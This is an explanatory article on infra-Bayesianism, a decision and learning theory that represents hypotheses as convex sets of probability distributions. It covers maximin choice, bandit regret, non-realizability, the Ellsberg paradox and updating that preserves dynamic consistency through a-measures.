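# Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and learnability with convex sets of environments

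## Learning to act when no available model is exactly right

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose models of the world are never exactly right. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, and her collaborator Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis assigns a definite probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of such assignments, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members, and the agent values an action by its worst expected result under any member of the set. Such a set can be right about one small part of the world and leave the rest open. But if the set is wide enough, every action has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The theory's usefulness therefore depends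 on how wide the sets can be, and how many of them an agent can choose among, before worst-case reasoning no longer helps it decide how to act.

### Bandits, policies and regret

The simplest learning problem in this field is the bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Suppose a player has two machines and 1,000 rounds. The left machine pays $1 with probability 0.5, and the player knows this. The right machine pays $1 with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and the player does not know which.

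The player is the agent, the machines are the arms, the dollar is the reward, and 1,000 is the horizon, usually written $T$. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, based on the history and the agent's latest action. In a bandit, these probabilities depend only on the latest action. The agent's *hypothesis class* in this example consists of two candidate environments, which differ in the right arm. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, based on the history.

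Regret measures how well a policy copes with not knowing the environment. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $e$, where arm $a$ has expected reward $\mu_e(a)$, the definition in Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, amounts to

$$R_T(\pi,e) \;=\; T\cdot\max_a \mu_e(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is what an agent that knew the environment would expect to earn, and the second is what this policy expects to earn. A player who always pulls the left arm expects $500, which is the best possible if the right arm pays at 0.3 but $200 short if it pays at 0.7. Always pulling the right arm is best if it pays at 0.7 but falls $200 short if it pays at 0.3. A better policy pulls the right arm 50 times, keeps pulling it if it has paid more than 25 times, and otherwise switches permanently to the left. If the right arm is the worse one, the trial costs about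 $10, and the small chance of a misleading result adds about 20 cents to the expected loss. If the right arm is the better one, the expected loss is under 50 cents. Either way, regret is about a cent a round or less. With a longer horizon, the agent can run a longer trial that still takes up a smaller share of the rounds.

Standard algorithms do not use a fixed trial period. The upper confidence bound method adds to each arm's average payoff a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often, then pulls the arm with the highest total. If an arm's total is too high, pulling it soon lowers the total by shrinking the bonus. With $k$ arms, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{kT}$, so regret per round shrinks toward zero.

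Some work instead uses an infinite horizon and discounts future rewards. It multiplies the reward in round $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and rescales the total by a factor of $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the total depends mostly on roughly the first 1,000 rounds, so letting $\gamma$ approach 1 is similar to lengthening a finite horizon.

A Bayesian agent also needs a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. If it starts at even odds between the two environments and sees the right arm pay seven times in ten pulls, the odds in favour of the 0.7 environment rise by a factor of $(7/3)^4$, about 30, which brings that environment's probability to 97 per cent.

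### When the truth is not among the models

All this assumed that one of the two environments was the real one. Learning theorists call this *realizability*, the assumption that the actual environment is exactly one of the agent's models. In Bayesian terms, the prior must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. If it does, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the actual probabilities, at least for the course of action the agent follows.

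Without realizability, the guarantee no longer holds. The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with coins. An agent believes that it is watching flips of a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips strictly alternate, the prediction settles near 1/2. The agent has missed the pattern, but no fixed bias would do better. The flips could instead come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips, the agent has seen five heads and predicts heads with probability 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. It then predicts tails with probability 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. This continues forever, with longer and longer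 stretches of error.

An agent cannot in practice use a hypothesis class so large that it must contain the truth. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large state space, and that the world's computational complexity is far beyond that of any agent inside it. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent itself. Kosoy described the consequence in a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." They therefore give probability one to something false. For the same reason, an agent cannot hold a perfect model of itself. Another difficulty resembles the paradoxes of logic, since an agent that learns of a prediction of its next act may do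 the opposite.

Functions that are hard to compute can still be easy to learn, so complexity and learning are less closely linked than this suggests. A reader's comment under the essay on Bayesianism describes a class of two functions on graphs. One returns the size of the largest clique (a set of points that are all joined to each other), and the other returns the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no two joined). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either in general, but a single graph is enough to tell them apart. If the graph has $n$ points and every pair is joined, the first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1. The person who replied in the same thread accepts the point but considers such cases contrived. Realizability requires a class that people can write down without already knowing everything, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains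 an exact description of the universe, and such a class is hard to imagine.

The problem is harder when the environment includes other agents. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe Alice and Bob, who play a known game, each assuming that the other's strategy lies in some class $H$. The question is whether both can have low regret. Suppose they play many rounds of matching pennies, and $H$ contains the strategies that show heads with some fixed probability. A good way to play against $H$ is to count the opponent's heads and respond to the tally. But a player who does that has no fixed probability of showing heads, so the counting strategy lies outside $H$. If Bob uses it, Alice's assumption about Bob is false. If counting strategies are added to $H$, the strategy that learns to beat them may be more complex still. The *grain-of-truth problem*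 is to find a natural and general class that contains a strategy for learning to play well against that class. As of October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak list it as open, despite some progress with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

The usual response to this problem is agnostic learning, which makes no assumptions about the environment and requires only that the agent do about as well as the best strategy in some comparison class. This can work in a bandit when the class is small, but regret grows as the square root of the number of strategies, and impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite classes. In reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situation the agent faces later, the agnostic problem usually can't be solved with any reasonable amount of data.

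### Low regret inside the class, total failure outside it

If we know only that an agent has low regret on a broad class of environments, we can't conclude that it will do even tolerably on environments outside the class. Matolcsi (2023) gives a small example of this in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

An agent repeatedly chooses between action X, which always has a loss of 0, and action Y, which always has a loss of 1. After each action it sees a 0 or a 1, which does not affect the loss. The hypothesis class contains every bandit, so under each hypothesis each action has a fixed probability of producing a 1. The agent should always play X. One alternative policy is to play Y as long as the observations alternate, starting with 0, and to switch permanently to X when the pattern first breaks.

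In every bandit this policy has very small regret. Say that Y produces 0 and 1 with equal chances. The agent plays Y in the first round for certain, in the second with probability 1/2, in the third with probability 1/4, and so on, which adds up to two wasted rounds in an entire lifetime. With discounting, the regret is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^k}{2^k} \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

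or about 0.002 when $\gamma = 0.999$, and it goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. (Matolcsi gives the fair coin as the worst case. Strictly, a bandit that shows 0 about 73 per cent of the time is slightly worse, at 2.15 wasted rounds, but the argument needs only that some such ceiling exists.) By the standard of classical regret, then, this policy has learned every bandit there is.

If the same agent faces an environment that produces 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, it incurs a loss of 1 in every round, and its regret is as large as possible. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because it weights each mistake by how likely the mistake is under some bandit, and no bandit makes a long alternation likely.

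A little noise in the observations does not prevent this failure either. Matolcsi gives a looser version of the policy that still plays Y after $n$ rounds if the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt{n}$ and at most $\sqrt{n}$ pairs of neighbouring observations are equal. Bandits rarely produce such a history for long, so regret inside the class still vanishes.

Enlarging the class removes this failure but leaves others possible. Suppose the class also contains environments with finitely many hidden states, where the agent can always return to a state it has left. A two-state machine produces the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the larger class has to behave well on that sequence. But the policy can still have the same flaw on the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on, the numbers that no square above 1 divides) and a 0 everywhere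 else. Every model in the class gives a long stretch of this sequence a vanishingly small probability. Yet the sequence is regular and has a short description, and a real environment might well produce something like it.

Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is unclear why any agent would have this flaw. One could demand more than low regret and choose the policy that does best on average under the prior. If the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability, that policy never plays Y. But suppose the agent cares about its observations and thinks its actions might influence them. Matolcsi imagines that the observations contain a Morse code message promising a long run of good observations if the agent plays Y for a while. The promise is false, and a new one follows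 each time it fails. If the agent's prior makes such messages very improbable unless they are true, the agent keeps playing Y at a loss for a non-negligible share of its life.

That prior is contrived too, and more natural ones may avoid the problem. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence has the same value, the predictor eventually gets those bits right, whatever the odd-numbered bits do. Matolcsi reports that it is unknown whether the predictor also learns the pattern when the even bits only lean toward one value. The difficulty is odd, because a person would spot a rule about the even bits almost at once, without any theory of the odd ones.

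### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Decision theorists developed a way to keep a rule and leave the rest open well before anyone applied it to these agents. It uses a *credal set*, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. The spread of the set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, to which the agent assigns no single probability.

Kosoy introduces the idea through the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and subjects price four tickets, each of which pays $100 if a given colour is drawn from a given urn. People usually price red and black equally within each urn, but they pay less for the urn II tickets than for the urn I tickets. No prior explains this. If a Bayesian gives red in urn II a probability of $q$, the red ticket is worth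 $100q$ dollars and the black one $100(1-q)$, which add up to $100, as they do for urn I, so the urn II tickets cannot both be worth less than the urn I tickets.

With a credal set $K$ in place of a prior, the agent picks the action whose worst expected reward is highest:

$$a^* \;=\; \arg\max_a\; \min_{P\in K}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(a,y)].$$

This is the *maximin* rule. Suppose the agent believes only that the chance of red in urn II lies in the interval [0.3, 0.7]. The red ticket does worst when the chance is 0.3, and is then worth $100 \times 0.3 = 30$ dollars. The black ticket does worst when the chance of red is 0.7, and is then also worth 30 dollars. In urn I, the interval is the single point 0.5, so each ticket is worth 50 dollars. The rule therefore reproduces people's choices, including their indifference between the colours.

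The two tickets on urn II together pay $100 for certain, but the agent values them at only $60 in total when it prices them separately. The $40 difference is the width of the interval times $100. At the full width, [0, 1], the agent won't pay anything for either ticket. A Bayesian might suggest putting a prior over the possible contents of the urn, but averaging over that prior gives a single probability of red again. By symmetry that probability is 0.5, which sets the price of each ticket at the $50 that people refuse to pay.

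Randomising can help a maximin agent, though it never helps an agent with a single prior. If the maximin agent flips a fair coin, independent of the urn, to decide which colour to back, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn holds, so the gamble as a whole is worth $50. Requiring the set of distributions to be convex doesn't change the worst-case expected reward, because a mixture of distributions never has a lower expected reward than the worst distribution in it.

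The minimum in the formula makes the decision look like a game against an opponent who picks the distribution. Infra-Bayesian writers call this opponent "nature" or "Murphy". For Kosoy, the opponent is only a mathematical representation of aversion to risk that the agent cannot quantify.

The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them in 1991. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supported the decision rule by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising the worst expected utility over a set of priors.

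Replacing probabilities with sets does not by itself fix the alternating failure. In Matolcsi's reworking of the example, each hypothesis confines the chance of a 1 to some interval, the same for both actions. Each observed 1 now adds a loss of 2, and playing Y still adds a loss of 1. If the interval's upper end is below 1, a long alternation is improbable under every distribution the hypothesis allows. If the upper end is 1, the hypothesis also allows an unbroken run of 1s, in which even an agent that always plays X loses 2 a round. Under alternation, the flawed agent also loses at most 2 a round on average, 1 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. In both cases, the flawed policy's worst case is barely worse than the best policy's, and its regret stays small. To do better, the agent needs a collection of sets that includes some constraining the order of the observations, and a prior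 over the collection so that it can learn which sets hold.

### From forum posts to learning theory

Kosoy came to credal sets from learning theory, as part of a research programme on AI alignment. She said on the AXRP podcast that she had heard only vaguely of imprecise probability when she had the idea. Her earlier posts dealt with "incomplete models". In August 2020 she and Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, replaced these with a series of posts that gave infra-Bayesianism its name. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits almost all the ideas and theorems to Kosoy, and the write-up and the fleshing out of the proofs to Appel. A note later added at the top directs newcomers elsewhere because the notation is now obsolete.

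Matolcsi then examined the guarantees in February 2023. Kosoy submitted her master's thesis on bandits with credal sets to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2024. She and Appel released their paper on regret bounds in April 2025. It appeared that year at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), where the thesis's "imprecise bandits" became "robust bandits", the name used since. In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) described a working implementation. Kosoy and Pathak's study of computation time came out that October.

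## Hypotheses as convex sets of environments

### Every other bit is 0

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits and has noticed only that every bit in an even position is 0. Diffractor and Vanessa use this kind of regularity as their first example of something an agent could hope to learn about a world too complicated to learn in full. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences that give probability 1 to the even bits being 0. The odd bits can be anything, including fair coin flips, the binary digits of pi, or a sequence no computer program could produce.

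The hypothesis fixes the even bits, which make up ten of the first 20, and the other ten can form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns. Restricted to those 20 bits, the set consists of the 1,024 distributions that put all their probability on one pattern, together with every mixture of them. The set is convex because if every distribution in a mixture assigns probability 1 to the fixed values of the even bits, the mixture does too.

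Suppose the agent guesses each bit in advance and earns 1 for each correct guess. It will always be right at the even positions if it guesses 0 there. At the odd positions, any fixed list of guesses could be wrong every time, because the set contains a sequence that differs from the list at each of them. The agent can therefore guarantee an average of 1/2 per bit, all from the even positions.

A Bayesian might prefer to average over the set and use the single resulting distribution. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked what an agent would lose by doing this. Kosoy first replied that it is unclear what averaging over the whole set would mean in an infinite-dimensional space. Her more basic reason, given in the 2021 interview on AXRP, was that any average the agent can compute makes definite predictions about the odd bits,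 so the agent is again assuming that they have low computational complexity.

Such an assumption can cost money. Suppose the average treats the odd bits as independent fair coin flips, and someone offers a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1. The Bayesian buys it, expecting to gain 5 cents. If the odd bits are all 0, it loses 45 cents and buys the next ticket too, because under independent flips earlier bits don't change its prediction. A more flexible prior would learn to predict an unbroken run of 0s but would fail on some other sequence, as Laplace's rule did on the doubling blocks. An agent that keeps the whole set doesn't buy, because in the worst case it would lose 45 cents.

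Several hypotheses can be true of the same sequence. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... satisfies both "every even bit is 0" and "every bit differs from the next". The intersection of the two hypotheses' sets of environments imposes both constraints. The convex hull of their union (the smallest convex set that contains both) is the strongest convex hypothesis that holds whenever either one does. These operations resemble the logical "and" and "or", and Kosoy hopes to use such a logic to build hypotheses.

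Intersection and convex hull do not obey the distributive law that "and" and "or" obey in ordinary logic. For example, suppose three hypotheses about a single bit set the chance of a 1 at exactly 0, exactly 1 and exactly 1/2. The convex hull of the first two is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so intersecting it with the third gives the third. But the third is disjoint from each of the first two, so intersecting it with each of them and then taking the convex hull gives the empty set.

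### Adding actions

The bit sequence takes no notice of what the agent does. For an agent whose actions matter, the simplest kind of hypothesis is a rule $K$ that assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $K(a)$ of distributions over the next outcome. Imagine two buttons and a lamp. Pressing the left button lights the lamp with a chance somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], and pressing the right button lights it with a chance of exactly 0.5. The hypothesis $H_K$ is the set of all environments $e$ that satisfy

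$$e(\,\cdot\mid h,a)\in K(a)\qquad\text{for every history } h \text{ and action } a.$$

Nature can thus choose a different distribution in every round, based on everything that has happened so far. One environment in the set lights the lamp with probability 0.7 after a round in which it was lit and 0.3 after a round in which it was dark, so the lamp tends to stay as it is. Another swaps the two probabilities. A third switches between them on a schedule that no program can compute. If every $K(a)$ contains just one distribution, $H_K$ contains just one environment, which is an ordinary bandit.

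A weaker form of ignorance is to assume that the left button has one fixed but unknown chance in [0.3, 0.7]. The agent could then estimate the chance from the first thousand presses and rely on the estimate for the next thousand. Under $H_K$ it can't, because the chance may be 0.7 for the first thousand presses and 0.3 from then on. $H_K$ lets the agent infer less from past presses, but it holds in many more environments.

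$H_K$ is convex too. A mixture of two environments behaves as if one of them were secretly picked at random at the start and used throughout. Given the history so far, the distribution of the next outcome is then a weighted average of the two environments' distributions, with weights that depend on how probable each environment made that history. Both distributions are in $K(a)$, which is convex, so their average is also in $K(a)$.

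In reinforcement learning, the outcome usually depends on the agent's current state as well as its action. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* handles this by assigning a credal set over next states to each pair of state and action. The result closely resembles a two-player stochastic game, in which the moves of the agent and nature jointly determine the next state. Such a model can also deliberately simplify a more detailed process. The modeller combines many detailed states into one and uses the credal set to cover the differences among them. The agent then has guarantees about the full process without knowing its details.

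In the most general form, a hypothesis $H$ is any closed, convex set of environments. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The utility that a policy $\pi$ guarantees under $H$ is

$$V_H(\pi)\;=\;\min_{e\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}[U],$$

and the maximin value of $H$ is the largest $V_H(\pi)$ that any policy achieves. If the actual environment belongs to $H$, the agent does at least this well in expectation, and it usually does better, because the actual environment is rarely the worst one in the set.

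Two different sets of environments can have the same guarantees for every deterministic policy. For example, with two actions and two outcomes, a hypothesis might contain one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, doesn't change the guarantees, because an agent that takes action 0 can't tell it from the first environment and an agent that takes action 1 can't tell it from the second. For this reason, Diffractor and Vanessa's fundamental object is instead a *belief function*, which maps each policy to the set of distributions over histories that the policy might produce. The third environment is redundant only because they restrict agents to deterministic policies. If the agent flips a coin to choose its action and earns 1 when the outcome differs from the action, it expects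 1/2 in the first two environments and 0 in the third.

### Closing, mixing and flipping coins

The definition requires sets to be closed and convex, without losing generality. As the last section explained, adding mixtures to a set leaves its worst case unchanged. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) gives an example in which Kate, who is saving for retirement, consults three experts. Their chances that the economy will grow, stay flat or shrink are (7/12, 1/3, 1/12), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). An investment that pays 1 in a growing economy, 1/2 in a flat one and 0 in a shrinking one has expected payoffs of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 under the three forecasts. Any mixture of the forecasts gives an expected payoff between 1/4 and 3/4, so the worst case is still 1/4.

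Closing a set means adding the limits of its members. If Kate knew only that some chance was strictly above 0.3, the worst case would approach the value at 0.3 without reaching it. Closing the set adds the endpoint, so a minimum exists and equals the value that the other members approach.

With infinite sequences, closing a hypothesis can remove all its content. The hypothesis "some even bit is 1" includes sequences whose only 1 is at position 100, at position 1,000,000, and so on without limit. These converge to the sequence of all 0s, so closing the set adds it. In the same way, closing adds every other distribution, because a distribution in the set can match any other for arbitrarily long before the required 1 appears. But even before closing, the hypothesis was useless to an agent that discounts the future, since nature could always postpone the 1 until it no longer mattered.

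Mixing policies can improve the worst case, as the coin flip did for the bet on urn II. If an agent follows policy $\pi_1$ with probability $q$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, then

$$V_H\big(q\pi_1+(1-q)\pi_2\big)\;\ge\; q\,V_H(\pi_1)+(1-q)\,V_H(\pi_2).$$

The left side uses a single worst-case environment for both policies, while the right side can use a different one for each. In the bit-guessing game, guessing 0 at every odd position does worst when the odd bits are all 1, and guessing 1 does worst when they are all 0, so no sequence is the worst case for both. An agent that flips a fair coin for each odd guess guesses half the odd bits correctly in expectation, whatever the sequence, which raises its guarantee from 1/2 to 3/4 per bit.

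The improvement depends on nature choosing the bits without seeing the coin. Diffractor and Vanessa don't take that for granted. Their policies are deterministic, and an agent that wants to randomise has to consult a random number generator that belongs to the environment. The generator may be insecure, or biased by a magnetic field, or missing altogether. If the hypothesis lets nature read the coin before setting the odd bits, the guarantee drops back to 1/2. (They also need deterministic policies for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice.)

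### A prior over sets

An agent that learns needs more than one hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism gives each hypothesis $H_i$ a prior probability $\zeta_i$ and chooses the policy

$$\pi^*\;=\;\arg\max_\pi\;\sum_i \zeta_i\,\min_{e\in H_i}\mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}[U].$$

The agent assumes the worst case within each set, then takes a weighted average across sets. If each set has one member, this rule reduces to Bayesian expected utility.

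Taking a single minimum over the union of the sets can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent chooses once between a left arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a right arm about which it has two hypotheses. Under the first, which has prior 0.9, the right arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 lies in [0.6, 0.8]. Under the second, which has prior 0.1, it lies in [0, 0.2]. The weighted rule values the right arm at $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0=0.54$, so the agent pulls it. The minimum over the union is 0, so under that rule the agent pulls the left arm. It would do the same if the second hypothesis had a prior of one in a million, because the minimum over the union doesn't depend on the priors.

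In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy described an equivalent way to see the weighted rule. Averaging one distribution from each set, weighted by the prior, gives a mixture. The mixtures from all possible choices form a new convex set, and the agent applies the maximin rule to that set. In the example, the lowest possible chance for the right arm is the 0.54 just calculated, and the highest is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$, so the combined set is [0.54, 0.74]. Nature can choose any distribution within each set but can't change the prior weights on the sets. If it could, the combined set would be the convex hull of the union, [0, 0.8].

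The difference matters most when one hypothesis is very wide. Suppose the agent adds a hypothesis so wide that every policy has a worst case of 0 under it. Every policy then also has a worst case of 0 over the union, so the agent is indifferent among all its policies. In the weighted sum, the wide hypothesis adds 0 to every policy's value, so the agent's choice depends only on the other hypotheses.

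The prior assigns a probability to each set, even though the agent assigns none to the members within it. One justification is that the prior reflects how hard the hypotheses are to learn. A complicated hypothesis takes more evidence to pick out, and a low prior limits how much the agent sacrifices to do well under it. The agent could also use a credal set of priors and take the worst case over those as well. If that set contains a single prior, the result is the weighted rule. If it contains every prior, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst hypothesis, and the result is the minimum over the union. The agent can therefore choose any degree of caution between these two rules, but at the cautious end it loses the protection against very wide hypotheses.

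### When conditioning reverses a plan

So far, the agent has chosen a complete policy before its first observation. This soon becomes impractical. With two actions and two possible observations per round, a deterministic policy for five rounds consists of 31 decisions, so there are $2^{31}$ such policies, more than two billion. It would be easier for the agent to choose one action at a time, using beliefs updated on what it has observed.

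When an agent with a single distribution updates by Bayes' rule, it still wants to follow the plan it judged best before the update. Economists call this property *dynamic consistency*. The obvious extension to a credal set, *full Bayesian updating*, conditions every distribution in the set separately, but it does not preserve dynamic consistency.

An urn contains balls of three colours. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, the chance of blue is an unknown $b$ in [0, 2/3], and the chance of yellow is $2/3-b$. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or blue and receives 1 if the bet is right.

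Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on blue. This plan wins if the ball is blue or yellow, which has probability $b+(2/3-b)=2/3$ whatever $b$ is. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. The probability of that is $1-b$, which can be as low as 1/3.

Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and conditions each distribution on that. The probability of red becomes

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}\;=\;\frac{1}{1+3b},$$

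which runs from 1 at $b=0$ down to 1/3 at $b=2/3$. The probability of blue runs from 0 up to 2/3. A bet on red now has a worst case of 1/3 and a bet on blue has a worst case of 0, so the agent switches to red. Nothing unexpected has happened, since the agent had planned for exactly this announcement. An agent that updates this way ends up with the plan that guarantees only 1/3.

The reversal occurs because the payoff on yellow had protected the agent's bet on blue. When blue is rare, yellow is common, so the agent gets its money from yellow instead. Conditioning on "not yellow" removes that payoff from the calculation.

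Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use essentially the same urn with a narrower range of probabilities and find the same reversal. They also show that the reversal occurs under any updating rule that considers only what can still happen. Before the announcement, people typically prefer to bet on the colour with the known chance when yellow pays nothing, and on the other colour when yellow pays 1. After the announcement, the same balls are still possible and the same bets are on offer in both cases. Such a rule must therefore choose the same bet in both, which contradicts one of the two plans.

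Their own solution is to condition only some of the distributions, selected according to the choice problem. The selection can depend heavily on the options. In one variation, they add a safe option that pays 19/36 if the ball isn't yellow. After the announcement, the agent must then give the colour with the known chance a probability of at least 19/36 to preserve the best plan when yellow pays 0, but at most 17/36 to preserve the best plan when yellow pays 1, so no single updated set can preserve both plans.

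In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) derives full Bayesian updating from axioms, one of which is that payoffs in cases now ruled out should not affect preferences. She argues that a cautious agent shouldn't discard a distribution unless it is sure the distribution is wrong. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability. Kovach proposes a threshold between the two. Suppose Kate learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth, and her three experts had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Full Bayesian updating keeps all three experts, and maximum likelihood keeps only the third. If Kate keeps any expert whose probability was at least 60 per cent of the highest, she drops only the first. None of these rules preserves the best plan in every problem.

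Conditioning every distribution separately is consistent, however, if the credal set is *rectangular*, a condition that Kovach credits to Epstein and Schneider. A rectangular set allows any combination of its probabilities for the first observation with its conditional probabilities for what comes next. The urn's credal set is not rectangular because $b$ determines both the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow". To make it rectangular, one would have to let each of these vary independently over [1/3, 1]. The hypothesis would then be much wider, allowing any overall chance of red from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that it is exactly 1/3.

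The hypotheses $H_K$, in which nature chooses afresh each round, are already rectangular. A prior over several of them generally isn't, because nature's early choices within each set affect how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. So an agent that is still learning which hypothesis holds faces the updating problem even if each hypothesis is rectangular.

### Keeping track of the branch that did not happen

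Infra-Bayesianism preserves the plan by keeping two pieces of information that ordinary conditioning discards. After the announcement, the agent keeps each distribution's original mass on red and blue, without rescaling it to add up to 1. It then adds a constant equal to the expected utility from yellow under that distribution. For each $b$, the constant is $(2/3-b)\times 1$. The value of a bet is the mass on its colour plus the constant.

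| $b$ | Mass on red | Mass on blue | Constant from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Red's worst value is 1/3 and blue's is 2/3, as before the draw, so the agent still bets on blue. If yellow pays 0, the constants are all 0. Red's worst value is then 1/3 and blue's is 0, so the agent bets on red, again in line with its best plan.

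The mass alone wouldn't be enough, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward, but it doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan includes saying "tails" after tails, because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS.

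Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so their masses are equal. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the masses alone give the agent no reason to prefer either. But the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected utility in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those constants added, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails".

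The right answer also depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. If it would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". This limits how much work updating can save, because although the agent can wait to see the coin before choosing its next action, it still needs to know what it would have done, and how well it would have done, if the coin had landed the other way.

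As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, had already defined a family of update rules that fix a payoff on the unobserved event, and they favoured using the best possible prize. The agent then acts as if it would have had the best outcome had the event not occurred, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood updating. In the urn example, yellow pays the top prize of 1. Among the rows of the table, $b=2/3$ gives the lowest value to any bet that pays between 0 and 1, and it also makes "not yellow" most probable. On AXRP, Kosoy described the new contribution as the link to reinforcement learning, together with some generalisation.

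### A-measures and infradistributions

Each row of the table is an *a-measure*, a pair $(m,c)$ in which $m$ assigns nonnegative mass to outcomes and $c\ge 0$ is a constant. The mass need not add up to 1. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with total mass 1 and a constant of 0. For a set $B$ of a-measures, the worst-case value of a payoff function $f$ is

$$E_B(f)\;=\;\min_{(m,c)\in B}\Big(\int f\,dm+c\Big).$$

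To update on an event $L$, the agent needs the payoff $g$ that it would have received outside $L$. It cuts $m$ down to $L$ and moves the rest into the constant:

$$(m,c)\;\longmapsto\;\Big(m|_L,\;\;c+\int_{L^c} g\,dm\Big).$$

Let $v_0$ be the worst-case value, before the update, of receiving 0 everywhere in $L$ and $g$ outside it, and let $v_1$ be the corresponding value with 1 in place of 0. The agent can then rescale by subtracting $v_0$ from each constant and dividing every mass and constant by $v_1-v_0$, so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. Rescaling subtracts and divides by the same amounts for every bet, so the ranking of bets and the plan don't change.

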